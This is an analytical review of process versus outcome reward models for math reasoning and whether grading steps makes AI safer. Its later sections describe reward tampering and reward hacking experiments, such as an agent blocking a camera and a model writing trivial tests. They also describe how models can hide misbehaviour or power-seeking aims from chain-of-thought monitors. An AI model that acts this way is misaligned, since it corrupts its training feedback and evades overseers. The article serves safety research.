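# Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning: Do They Make AI Safer as Well as More Capable?

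## Step-by-step solutions and two ways of grading them

A process reward model is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution. An outcome reward model scores a solution by how likely it is to end in the right answer. Both grade text written by another model, usually a large language model, and researchers have compared them mostly on mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reported the first thorough comparison, on grade-school word problems, and found that the two kinds of grading led to similar numbers of right answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder problems and found that a process reward model picked out more right answers than an outcome reward model. The paper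 also argued that grading steps was safer, and concluded that this method had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better.

That conclusion combines a measurement with an argument about safety. Readers can't judge either without knowing what the graders evaluate and how researchers use the grades.

### A right answer with a wrong step

Language models solve more problems when they write out their working before they answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that one of their models solved 20.6% of a set of word problems when it wrote full solutions, compared with 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer. The written working, called a chain of thought, also gives a grader something to inspect besides the answer.

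Suppose a model is asked how many 15-seat minibuses a school needs to take four teachers and three classes of 12 pupils on a trip. It writes the four steps below.

| Step | Text of the step | Is the step right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three classes of 12 make 3 × 12 = 36 pupils. | Yes |
| 2 | With the four teachers, that makes 36 + 4 = 42 people. | No: the sum is 40 |
| 3 | 42 people in minibuses of 15 fill 42 ÷ 15 = 2.8 minibuses. | Follows from step 2 |
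| 4 | The school cannot hire part of a minibus, so it needs 3. | Yes |

The answer is right, because 40 ÷ 15 is about 2.7 and also rounds up to 3. An outcome label depends only on whether that 3 matches the reference answer, so the solution counts as correct. Step labels mark the first line correct and the second incorrect. Conventions differ on the remaining two lines. DeepMind's annotators identified the first major mistake, and the researchers labeled that step and every later one incorrect, because their label records whether the steps *so far* are correct. For most of its data, OpenAI stopped labeling after the first incorrect step.

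If the error were larger, and the second step read 36 + 4 = 50, the model would order four minibuses. The outcome label would change to incorrect without showing which step was wrong, while the step labels would stay the same.

Outcome supervision is training feedback based only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Process supervision costs much more. A short program can check a final answer by comparing two numbers, but neither research group could reliably automate checking the intermediate steps, so both hired people to do it.

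### How a language model becomes a grader

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Researchers turn one into a reward model by training it further on labeled solutions, so that it predicts a verdict at certain points. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model, or PRM, predicts the verdict as a single token after each step, and training raises the probability it gives to the label the human chose. It scores every step of a finished solution in one pass.

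Uesato and colleagues gave their PRM and their outcome reward model, or ORM, the same format. Both predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and the difference lies entirely in the training labels. For the ORM, every step of a solution carries the same label, which records whether that solution eventually reached the right answer. For the PRM, the label records whether the steps up to that point are correct. With *x* for the problem and *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ for the first *t* steps, the scores estimate two different probabilities:

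- ORM score after step *t* ≈ P(the final answer will be right, given *x* and *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)
- PRM score after step *t* ≈ P(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ are all correct, given *x* and *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

An ORM can therefore score each step too, but its score predicts whether the final answer will be correct. After the second line of the minibus solution, an ideal ORM would still give a high score, because 42 people and 40 people need the same number of minibuses. An ideal PRM would give that line a score near zero.

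In practice, a reward model trained only on final answers can evidently learn something about the quality of the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues, whose "verifiers" were ORMs under another name, show a solution with a right answer and a faulty explanation to which their verifier gave a low score. That score fit the faulty reasoning, even though the verifier's training labels would have counted the solution as correct. Because this is one hand-picked example, it doesn't show how often that happens.

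Comparing whole solutions takes one number for each. For an ORM, OpenAI used the prediction at the last token. For a PRM it multiplied the step scores together, which gives the probability that every step is correct:

score(solution) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If a PRM gave the four minibus steps 0.97, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.96, the solution's score would be their product, about 0.09, so one bad step is enough to make the whole score low. Multiplying also tends to give longer solutions lower scores. Four steps at 0.98 each come to 0.92, while twenty come to 0.67. OpenAI tried using the lowest step score instead, but the product worked better.

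### Choosing among solutions, or training on the scores

Researchers put these scores to two uses, and much of the later dispute turns on the difference between them.

A reward model can be used to select among solutions. In best-of-*N* selection, the model that writes the solutions, called the generator, makes *N* attempts at the same problem, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the attempt with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues usually set *N* to 100. They found that accuracy rose up to about 400 attempts and then began to fall, which they attributed to the larger samples turning up solutions that the reward model scored too highly.

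Any such method has to outperform majority voting, a simple method that needs no reward model. The generator again writes many solutions, and the system returns the most common final answer. If 40 of 100 attempts at the minibus problem end in 3 and no other number gets more than 25, the system returns 3. Majority voting is a strong baseline for arithmetic, but it doesn't use the working, and it needs answers that match exactly, so it is of little use for an essay or a proof. Uesato and colleagues combined the two approaches by weighting each solution's vote by its reward-model score.

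The other use is reinforcement learning, which trains the generator itself, called the policy in this setting. DeepMind used expert iteration. In each round, the policy generated 96 solutions per problem, the ORM selected the best one, and the researchers trained the policy to imitate the selected solutions. With the PRM, they worked one step at a time. The policy generated 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM selected one, and the solution continued from there.

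In best-of-*N*, the reward model filters solutions the generator has already written, and the generator does not change. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including solutions it scores highly by mistake. A reward model that works as a filter might therefore fail as a training signal, so the two uses need separate tests.

Lightman and colleagues tested reward models only as a way to select among a generator's solutions. They held the generator fixed and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, which they called "a natural next step". OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread on this point because it opens with a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". OpenAI used the step labels to train the grader. It trained the generator on about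 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, as it did the graders, and then briefly on solutions that put each step on its own line, but never on a reward model's scores. The 2023 accuracy figures therefore measure how well the grader selects solutions, while much of the safety argument concerns how step-by-step rewards would affect a model in training.

### The two problem sets

The DeepMind study used GSM8K, a dataset that Cobbe and colleagues had released with their verifiers. It contains about 8,500 word problems that people wrote for it, roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. In a typical problem, a woman bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each gets six. Solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. The dataset includes solutions in ordinary language,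 which gave DeepMind examples of sound reasoning to train on. All the answers are whole numbers, so they are easy to check automatically. Cobbe's team at OpenAI had workers solve the problems again and estimated that fewer than 2% contain a serious error.

OpenAI's 2023 study used MATH, a collection of competition problems that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. It has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, sorted by subject and difficulty. In one of the easier problems, the solver must find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues built a simpler dataset, partly because they thought MATH was too hard to measure progress on easily. By 2023 OpenAI wanted the harder set, but with more problems to train on, so it moved 4,500 of the test problems into its training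 data and evaluated its models on the remaining 500, which were randomly chosen.

### From verifiers to process supervision

This line of work developed over four publications in under two years. In October 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers on final answers alone, and acknowledged that some solutions with flawed reasoning would pass as correct. In April 2022 the research organization Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by its members Stuhlmüller and Byun that treated the choice of feedback as a question of AI safety. The essay describes a spectrum from systems that people build from steps they understand and supervise directly to systems that people optimize as a whole for good results. It credits its ideas mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato. Seven months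 later Uesato was one of three joint first authors on the DeepMind paper, which cites the essay and compares process and outcome feedback on GSM8K. In May 2023 OpenAI followed with a paper that used a similar method, a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. Its primary authors included Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, who had also been lead authors on the 2021 verifier paper.

Ought's essay is mainly about tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, where good outcome data is expensive or impossible to get and people have to trust a conclusion because of how someone reached it. Its example is a review of the medical literature on iron supplements, which involves searching for studies, discarding those that are biased or irrelevant, and combining the rest. Mathematics was a convenient place to run the test because both kinds of label are available, so researchers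 can train both kinds of grader and count right answers. Ought's tasks may have no right answers to count. Applying a result from mathematics to them therefore requires further argument, and Lightman and colleagues wrote that they did not know how far their result would generalize.

### What a negative alignment tax would be

An alignment tax is the performance that a developer gives up by using a safer method. As a formula:

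alignment tax = performance of the best available alternative − performance of the safer method

If the best alternative solves 80% of a set of problems and the safer method solves 75%, the tax is five percentage points. If the safer method solves 85%, the tax is minus five percentage points.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by Christiano, who described it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The older version concerned extra development time. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on the website Arbital, where Yudkowsky published much of his work on alignment, proposes that a careful project would need at least 50% longer, or two years more, than one that cut every corner.

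Later experiments on language models narrowed the term to mean lost performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) reported no significant tax for larger models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) called for techniques with a low tax, so that developers of more capable systems would have no incentive to leave them unaligned. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2023 OpenAI paper, recounts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that training made the first version of the 2022 paper's model, InstructGPT, worse at some tests of question answering and translation, and that the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

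Calling the tax on process supervision negative requires separate evidence that the method is safer and that it performs better. Counting right answers can show only that it performs better. If step grading were no safer than answer grading, a gain in accuracy would be an ordinary technical improvement, and the word "tax" would not apply.

The size and sign of the alignment tax also depend on the method used for comparison. Lightman and colleagues compared their PRM with their own ORM and with majority voting, all choosing among solutions from the same generator. These were reasonable baselines in 2023, but a better way of training on outcomes would increase the tax, and could turn it from negative to positive, even if the safer method stayed the same.

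Besides the performance tax, Leike counts the labor and computing that go into aligning a model as a development tax, and the delay before release as a separate tax. OpenAI's best process reward model was trained on about 800,000 human step labels, whereas the answer checks for its outcome reward model required almost no resources. By his definition, process supervision carried a substantial development tax in 2023, even where its performance tax was negative.

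## The claimed benefits and the main objections

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made their safety case in two paragraphs near the end of their 2023 paper. They argued from what each kind of feedback rewards and reported no safety experiment of their own there. Critics have since disputed both the argument and its link to the accuracy results.

### OpenAI's case for rewarding steps

Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards an aligned chain of thought, whereas outcome supervision uses correct answers as a proxy for aligned behavior. They added that outcome supervision is harder to scrutinize and conveys people's preferences less precisely. In the worst case, they wrote, a model could learn to exploit the reward signal and become misaligned as a result. They also expected process supervision to produce more interpretable reasoning,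 because it encourages models to follow a process that people endorse.

The rest of the argument is about adoption. Competition pushes developers to deploy the most capable model, so a safer method that lowers performance may go unused. If grading steps raises performance, even a developer with little interest in safety has a reason to do it. Lightman and colleagues believed wider use would have good side effects for alignment.

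They explained the gain in accuracy by credit assignment, which means working out which part of a failed solution caused the failure. Suppose a generator gets a hard ten-step problem wrong 95% of the time. Learning that one more attempt failed provides less than a tenth of a bit of information, because failure was almost certain. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of the ten steps, learning its location provides about 3.3 bits. Step labels give the grader that location directly, whereas a grader trained on outcomes has to infer it from many examples.

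OpenAI worded the claim differently in its paper and its announcement. The paper states that the results "show that process supervision in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". Two sentences later, it adds that nobody knows how broadly the results apply outside mathematics. The announcement limits the claim itself with the words "at least in the math domain". It omits the paper's phrase "inherently safer" and warning about exploited rewards, and it offers "the best of both worlds" only if the results generalize. Quoting the paper's sentence alone makes OpenAI's claim sound broader than it was.

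For "inherently safer", the paper cites an essay by Ought, which called process supervision "safety by construction". Ought argues that people can't fully specify a goal such as avoiding side effects they would dislike if they understood them, so developers optimize measurable stand-ins that don't fully separate what is good from what seems good. As AI systems improve, more of the optimization goes into producing high measurements, and if the easiest way to do that is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, a system will eventually do so. People can avoid this if they understand the role of every component and have reason to expect each one to fill it. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope on these grounds before anyone had seen it work.

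A language model trained on step labels writes separate, readable steps, but one large neural network produces all of them. Ought placed neural networks at least partly on the outcome side of its spectrum, because training adjusts every layer to whatever makes the whole network perform well. As a remedy, Ought proposed limiting how much computation happens where people can't inspect it, which step labels don't do. OpenAI's citation of Ought's essay therefore supports a weaker claim than "inherently safer".

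The essay does show why a negative alignment tax would matter. Ought thought that developers could almost always improve a system on any single metric by optimizing it as a whole, and pointed out that systems optimized this way had already displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. By that reasoning, safer methods would normally perform worse and be replaced. An experiment in which grading steps also improved the final answers was evidence that safer methods might not have this disadvantage.

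Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind gave a more conditional recommendation. They judged outcome feedback appropriate where developers have a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback most appropriate elsewhere. They gave the example of computer chip design, where developers can optimize a layout by measuring its area and power consumption, but grading the design process takes detailed expert knowledge. Training with process feedback favors steps that people can follow, but the team listed this benefit among motivations that nobody had yet validated empirically.

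### Why rating each action separately could prevent tampering

The same list includes the most fully developed safety argument for process supervision. It concerns tampering, in which an AI system corrupts the feedback used to train it. Uesato and colleagues imagined an assistant that deals with the same users repeatedly. If its developers train it to maximize total user satisfaction, it can score higher by steering people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, the assistant may still change what people want, but those later changes don't raise the rating of the action that caused them, so training doesn't reinforce the steering.

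This argument holds only if the training method keeps the ratings separate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, showed that giving every step its own reward isn't enough. With *r*ₜ for the reward at step *t*, and leaving aside any discount on later rewards, the two training methods they compared choose the action at that step as follows:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes *r*ₜ + the expected value of (*r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T), where *T* is the last step.
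- MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, maximizes *r*ₜ alone. An overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later forms part of *r*ₜ.

In one simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent on a grid has to push a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gains one point per box and loses 0.01 per step. It can block the camera with one box and then push two into the hole. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, but ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces it because the extra point gained later counts toward the same total. MONA gives the agent no credit for that later point. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same pattern in a language model that wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. The model learned to write valid but trivial tests under ordinary reinforcement learning, even though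 each of the two steps had its own reward, but not under MONA.

When Uesato and colleagues trained a policy with their process reward model, they treated each step as a separate episode, which satisfies MONA's condition. A developer loses MONA's protection by adding up the step scores over a whole solution and training on the total.

An action can also corrupt its own rating. DeepMind researchers had analyzed that problem two years before the math study, in work that also had Jonathan Uesato as a lead author. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, modeled the feedback as a sum:

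rating received = supervisor's true rating of the action + corruption caused by the action

An agent that maximizes this sum will tamper whenever the second term is large enough. The proposed remedy, decoupled approval, has the agent draw two actions independently, carry out one and ask for a rating of the other. Any corruption then comes from an action other than the one being rated, so on average it doesn't change which action looks best. The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount, which excludes many realistic forms of tampering.

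They tested the idea in a simulated world where the agent could change its recorded score by moving two blocks. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tampered in 78% of episodes. When it optimized only the approval of each action, the rate fell to 18% or 26%, depending on the algorithm, and it tampered only when it came across the blocks while doing its task. Decoupling lowered the rate to 6% or 12%. An agent trained on a score it could not alter still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. These figures support the tampering argument, but the conditions were favorable because the approval came from a network trained on the true reward. Human raters would sometimes misjudge an action's consequences.

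The protection may also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could teach a system to play such a move, because its overseers would not have foreseen the benefit. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. In their experiments, reward hacking returned when approval depended on what happened after the action, so they advise against basing step ratings on outcomes. That advice rules out a cheap way of labeling a math step, in which a model completes the solution several times from that step and a program counts the right answers. The form of process supervision with the clearest argument against tampering may therefore have a positive alignment tax.

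Mathematics problems can't test the tampering argument. As Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind noted, the only actions in GSM8K are reasoning steps. There is no user whose preferences might change partway through, and a solution can't alter the answer key. A solution can mislead the grader, but this is a misjudgment of the text rather than tampering, and rating steps separately doesn't prevent it. A wrong step in arithmetic also usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers already favors right steps, whereas manipulating a user can increase reported satisfaction. Uesato and colleagues therefore expected training on outcomes to produce a sound process more often in math than in other domains.

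### Did the experiments measure safety?

In 2023, a user of the AI safety forum LessWrong posted an excerpt from OpenAI's announcement, and several readers objected in short, informal comments. One asked what an unaligned chain of thought would look like and what alignment means when the task is to solve a math problem, but allowed that the full paper might answer this. Another found the arguments for a negative alignment tax compelling, but noted that the experiments tested capabilities and were related to safety only by analogy. A third sarcastically called it shocking that more laborious human feedback had produced a better result.

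A serious problem with the inference underlies the first two comments. A negative tax requires a safer method, but the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected recorded only whether a piece of mathematics was correct, reasonable and easy to check. A model would have passed or failed on its algebra, whether or not its aims were harmful. The experiment could therefore have produced the same results even if step grading had no effect on how safely a model behaves. Mathematics is also a poor domain in which to look for such an effect, because right answers and right steps go together more closely there than in most of the tasks that worry safety researchers. And since OpenAI did not train the generator on the graders' scores, the study could not have detected a change in the generator's behavior.

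Lightman and colleagues answer the question about unaligned reasoning in math by saying that models show "misaligned behavior" when they reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning. They cite the DeepMind study as evidence that process supervision reduces this behavior. Uesato and colleagues had measured these errors for a safety reason, since an automatic check of the answer doesn't catch them. The analogy with manipulation partly holds, because in both cases rewarding results reinforces a process that people would reject if they examined it. It doesn't extend to motive, since a slip in arithmetic requires no intention to deceive. OpenAI's accuracy figure doesn't measure how often models reach right answers through incorrect reasoning, because it counts any selected solution with the right final answer as a success. Direct evidence has to come from studies in which people checked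 the steps.

The sarcastic comment is about a different issue, whether the comparison was fair. OpenAI stopped labeling at the first mistake partly to limit the advantage of step labels. Ignoring answers that are right by luck, both kinds of feedback then indicate that every step of a correct solution is right. For an incorrect solution, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. If Lightman and colleagues were right about credit assignment, that extra information produced the gain, and a developer could want it for reasons unrelated to safety. This fits OpenAI's argument about adoption, which depends on developers choosing the method out of self-interest, but it doesn't support the premise that the method is safer.

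### The case for leaving reasoning ungraded

Some later researchers agree that grading shapes what models write in their reasoning, but consider this a danger. Their argument concerns reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI adopted a version of this argument less than a year and a half after promoting process supervision. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, OpenAI said that it might one day monitor the hidden reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. It wrote that this would require the model to have "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", and concluded that it therefore could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users.

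*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in detail. Bowen Baker was a senior author, and John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper; all three had worked on OpenAI's 2023 study. The paper argues that when developers reward only the final result, the reasoning is under no pressure except to help produce that result. It can therefore contain things that training discourages a model from showing in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. An automated monitor can read this reasoning and block an action or refer it to a person.

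Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful information in a model's written reasoning. First, nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers allow has to pass through written tokens, so on hard enough tasks the model must write something down and then use it. Second, a model may write out its plans on easier tasks even when it doesn't need to, though this evidence is less dependable. Neither reason guarantees that the useful information will appear in the text or that people will understand it.

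Grading the reasoning could remove this evidence. Baker and other OpenAI researchers examined this risk in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), the main source for this argument. When models exploit a flaw in their reward, their reasoning often refers to it openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". If a developer penalizes such phrases, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up the exploit or by keeping it and leaving out the phrase. The reward on the reasoning is the same either way. Korbak and colleagues explicitly apply this concern to process supervision, citing both the DeepMind and the OpenAI math papers. Their examples include rewards for shorter reasoning, a certain style, the absence of offensive content, and valid steps.

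Even weak pressure might teach a model to leave such evidence out of its reasoning. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), considered a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the episodes in which a grader sees its reasoning. If the grader gives lower scores only in those episodes, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goals while still having them, and a general test of how easily people can monitor the model might show no change. Redwood was reviewing a case in which OpenAI had graded some reasoning by mistake, and estimated a roughly 3% chance that the released models had learned to suppress this kind of evidence.

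Much of the disagreement with OpenAI's 2023 position is about the purpose of the written reasoning. Rewarding correct steps helps to produce the worked solution a student wants, but a monitor uses the text as evidence about the model, including its mistakes, shortcuts and bad intentions. A developer might try to serve both purposes by leaving the private reasoning ungraded and grading the steps of a separate solution written for the reader. Korbak and colleagues warn that even this could affect the reasoning, since largely the same weights produce both texts. Their objection is much weaker for best-of-*N* selection, which does not change the generator.

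They did not argue for a permanent ban. They thought it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of process supervision could make models substantially safer by changing how they reason. If the improvement were large and the loss of monitorability small, developers might reasonably accept the loss. The choice therefore depends on evidence about both effects, and OpenAI may have been right in 2023 about some kinds of grading.

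By late 2026 researchers also doubted that leaving reasoning alone would keep it informative. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, partly because stronger models can do more without writing anything down (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Redwood Research warned against focusing too narrowly on accidental grading, since a model can also pick up uninformative habits from the output of earlier models. Bakker and Anwar propose a different reward, which increases with how much the chain of thought reveals about the model's output (*Monitorability Is Trainable*, 2026). It requires no judgment of whether the reasoning looks correct or well-intentioned, so it avoids training a model to satisfy a monitor. They call for more work on whether the improvement survives further training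 and deliberate evasion. If it does, developers could reward reasoning without requiring the human approval that was central to OpenAI's case.

### Five questions for the evidence

The arguments for and against grading steps depend on five questions that experiments can at least partly answer.

1. Does grading steps produce more right answers than grading results? The answer may differ between selecting solutions and training the generator.
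2. Does it reduce the number of right answers that models reach by wrong steps? This is the closest that mathematics comes to a test of unaligned reasoning.
3. What did people approve when they labeled the steps? OpenAI described the resulting reasoning as "endorsed by humans", while its critics saw only a check on the mathematics.
4. Are step scores harder to exploit than outcome rewards once a model trains on them? The tampering argument gives a reason to expect so under strict conditions, but a model might still learn to write steps that merely look right to the grader.
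5. Does graded reasoning remain readable, and does it still reflect what led the model to its answer? Lightman and colleagues expected grading to make reasoning more interpretable, whereas Korbak and colleagues fear that it could make the text look better while revealing less about the model.

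## The 2022 grade-school experiment: similar answers, fewer wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind counted wrong final answers and also had people check solutions with right answers for wrong steps, the closest thing mathematics has to unaligned reasoning. Supervising steps produced about as many right answers as supervising results, and fewer of those answers had wrong steps behind them. However, most of the improvement in the steps came from training the model to imitate human-written solutions, or from selecting solutions with a reward model of either kind. The process reward model added little beyond what the outcome reward model provided.

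The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the term "outcome reward model" to this 2022 study, which compared outcome and process reward models.

### How DeepMind built the models it compared

Every model in the comparison started as the same language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Uesato and colleagues trained the models on 7,118 GSM8K problems, kept 256 more for validation, and tested on 1,319.

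The DeepMind researchers started the model in one of two ways. In few-shot prompting, the model saw five worked examples in its prompt and continued in the same way, with no change to its parameters. In supervised finetuning, they trained it to reproduce the human-written solutions in GSM8K, for slightly more than two passes through the training set. They counted this as process supervision because the model learns from every step a person wrote. OpenAI later used the term more narrowly, for labels on the steps of a model's own solutions, and this difference affects which conclusions DeepMind's results can support.

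The researchers could follow either start with five rounds of expert iteration, which trains the policy to imitate a selection of its own attempts. The three versions select attempts differently. Final-answer training keeps solutions that reach the right number, regardless of the working. It keeps all of them from the few-shot start, but only one per problem, chosen at random, from the imitation start. Training against the ORM keeps the single highest-scoring solution, even if its answer is wrong. Training against the PRM selects one step at a time instead of whole solutions. The researchers chose the best of the five rounds by its error on the test problems, so all the reinforcement-learning results may look slightly better than they would on new problems.

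Every PRM in the study began as a trained ORM, which the team then trained further on human step labels. The ORM had learned from 96 solutions per problem. The team had only 9,856 step labels, covering 1,560 solutions, which was too few to train a PRM from scratch.

At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote, either plain or weighted by reward-model scores, determined the final answer. Raters read only one of the solutions with that answer, which was the highest-scoring one or, if there was no reward model, a random one. A reward model could therefore reduce the number of wrong steps raters saw without changing the policy.

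### Trace error

To measure the quality of the working, Uesato and colleagues defined a second error rate alongside the share of wrong answers:

trace error = right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step ÷ all right-answer solutions

The researchers left out solutions with wrong answers because those are easy to catch. A tutoring program, for example, could withhold any solution whose answer doesn't match the key, but it would still show students a bad explanation that happened to reach the right answer.

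The paper illustrates this with a solution that the researchers selected for its bad reasoning. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. A model that started from few-shot prompting and was then trained on final answers correctly works out that he uses six masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two, and answers 12. The arithmetic and the answer are right, but the sentences meant to justify them are nonsense.

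Five errors they drew at random from the same model are more varied. In one, Sam has a target of 120 crates of bread and sells 65, so he misses it by 55. The model first subtracts 55 from 120 to get 65, treats the 65 as the number sold, and subtracts again to reach 55, so its reasoning is wrong but its answer is correct. In another, a rater had objected to a blank line before the final answer, but the researchers would have accepted the solution. None of the five involves anything like a hidden aim. Trace error measures whether the written reasoning is coherent, and the researchers cautioned that the text need not match the computation inside the model.

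The measure is also noisy. Two people rated each of about 200 right-answer solutions per model, and the published rate averages their verdicts. The paper also gives a range for each rate, from the share of solutions that both raters faulted to the share that at least one faulted. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so two people who each passed nearly everything would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

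### The results

The table covers the ten models whose steps people rated. "Few-shot" and "imitation" are the starting points.

| Start | Reinforcement learning on | Selection by | Final-answer error | Trace error (rater range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | Final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Imitation | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
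| Few-shot | Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | Final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Few-shot | ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation | ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation | PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

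Uesato and colleagues emphasized an accuracy comparison between the most outcome-based method, which trains a few-shot model on final answers, and plain imitation of human solutions. With majority voting, the first got 23.5% of answers wrong and the second 22.3%. With an ORM selecting the solutions, the figures were 16.6% and 14.8%. These gaps are about 16 and 24 of the 1,319 test problems, and neither is clearly larger than chance would produce. The two reward models differed even less. Error rates were 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM when they selected solutions, and 12.7% and 12.9% when they provided the training signal. The alignment tax on supervising steps was about zero, measured by final answers.

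The team also tested its models, without further training, on 633 pre-algebra problems from the harder MATH dataset. All six reported variants got 63% to 68% of the problems wrong, and the type of supervision made no visible difference.

These error rates are out of date. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, report that a model with about a tenth as many parameters as the 2022 model answered 93.8% of GSM8K problems correctly by majority vote among eight attempts. The 2022 rates of faulty working don't apply to such models either.

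The two methods differed much more in their working than in their answers. Without a reward model, the few-shot policy trained on final answers had a trace error of 19.8%, against 11.4% for imitation. Out of 100 problems, that means about 61 solutions with a right answer and sound steps for the few-shot policy, and 69 for imitation. The rater ranges overlap widely, at 7.9% to 31.7% for the few-shot policy and 4.8% to 18.0% for imitation. Imitation has the lower error rate whether one counts only the errors that both raters saw or every error that either saw, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

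### Where the low trace error came from

According to the paper's abstract, trace error fell from 14.0%, the best earlier result, to 3.4%. In the results table, the 3.4% belongs to a model that was trained first by imitation and then on ORM scores, with an ORM selecting its solutions. The same model had the lowest final-answer error, 12.7%. It used no process reward model and no step labels, although it had learned from thousands of human solutions. The paper's conclusion attributes the 3.4% to imitation with PRM selection, which the table lists at 3.5%.

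The range for that model starts at 0.0%, which means the two raters never both faulted the same solution. Only one rater found each of the errors counted in the 3.4%.

The models differ in several ways, so the most informative comparisons are between pairs that differ in only one. Selecting with an ORM instead of a majority vote reduced the imitation policy's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. The error also fell under the strict count, from 4.8% to 0.6%, and under the lenient one, from 18.0% to 8.3%. Among models that trained on final answers and used an ORM for selection, trace error was 12.4% with a few-shot start and 3.7% with an imitation start.

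Replacing the ORM with a PRM had no such effect. As a selector, the PRM had a trace error of 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for the ORM, a difference of about two solutions in 200. As a training signal, it did slightly worse, at 3.8% against 3.4%. The experiment had so few step labels, and its PRM was built on top of an ORM, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, finding none weakens OpenAI's use of the DeepMind paper as evidence that process supervision reduces right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The paper supports that claim for imitation of human solutions, but it shows only that step-labeled reward models, the kind of process supervision OpenAI was promoting, did about as well as outcome reward models.

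One summary claim in the DeepMind paper is also too broad. Uesato and colleagues write that all models trained directly on final answers had high trace error, 12.4% at best. This is true of the few-shot start, but from the imitation start, their table lists 3.7% for a model that trained on final answers and then used an ORM to select solutions. Once a model had learned from human solutions, training on final answers did little harm to its reasoning steps. With majority voting, trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which the researchers did not consider statistically significant.

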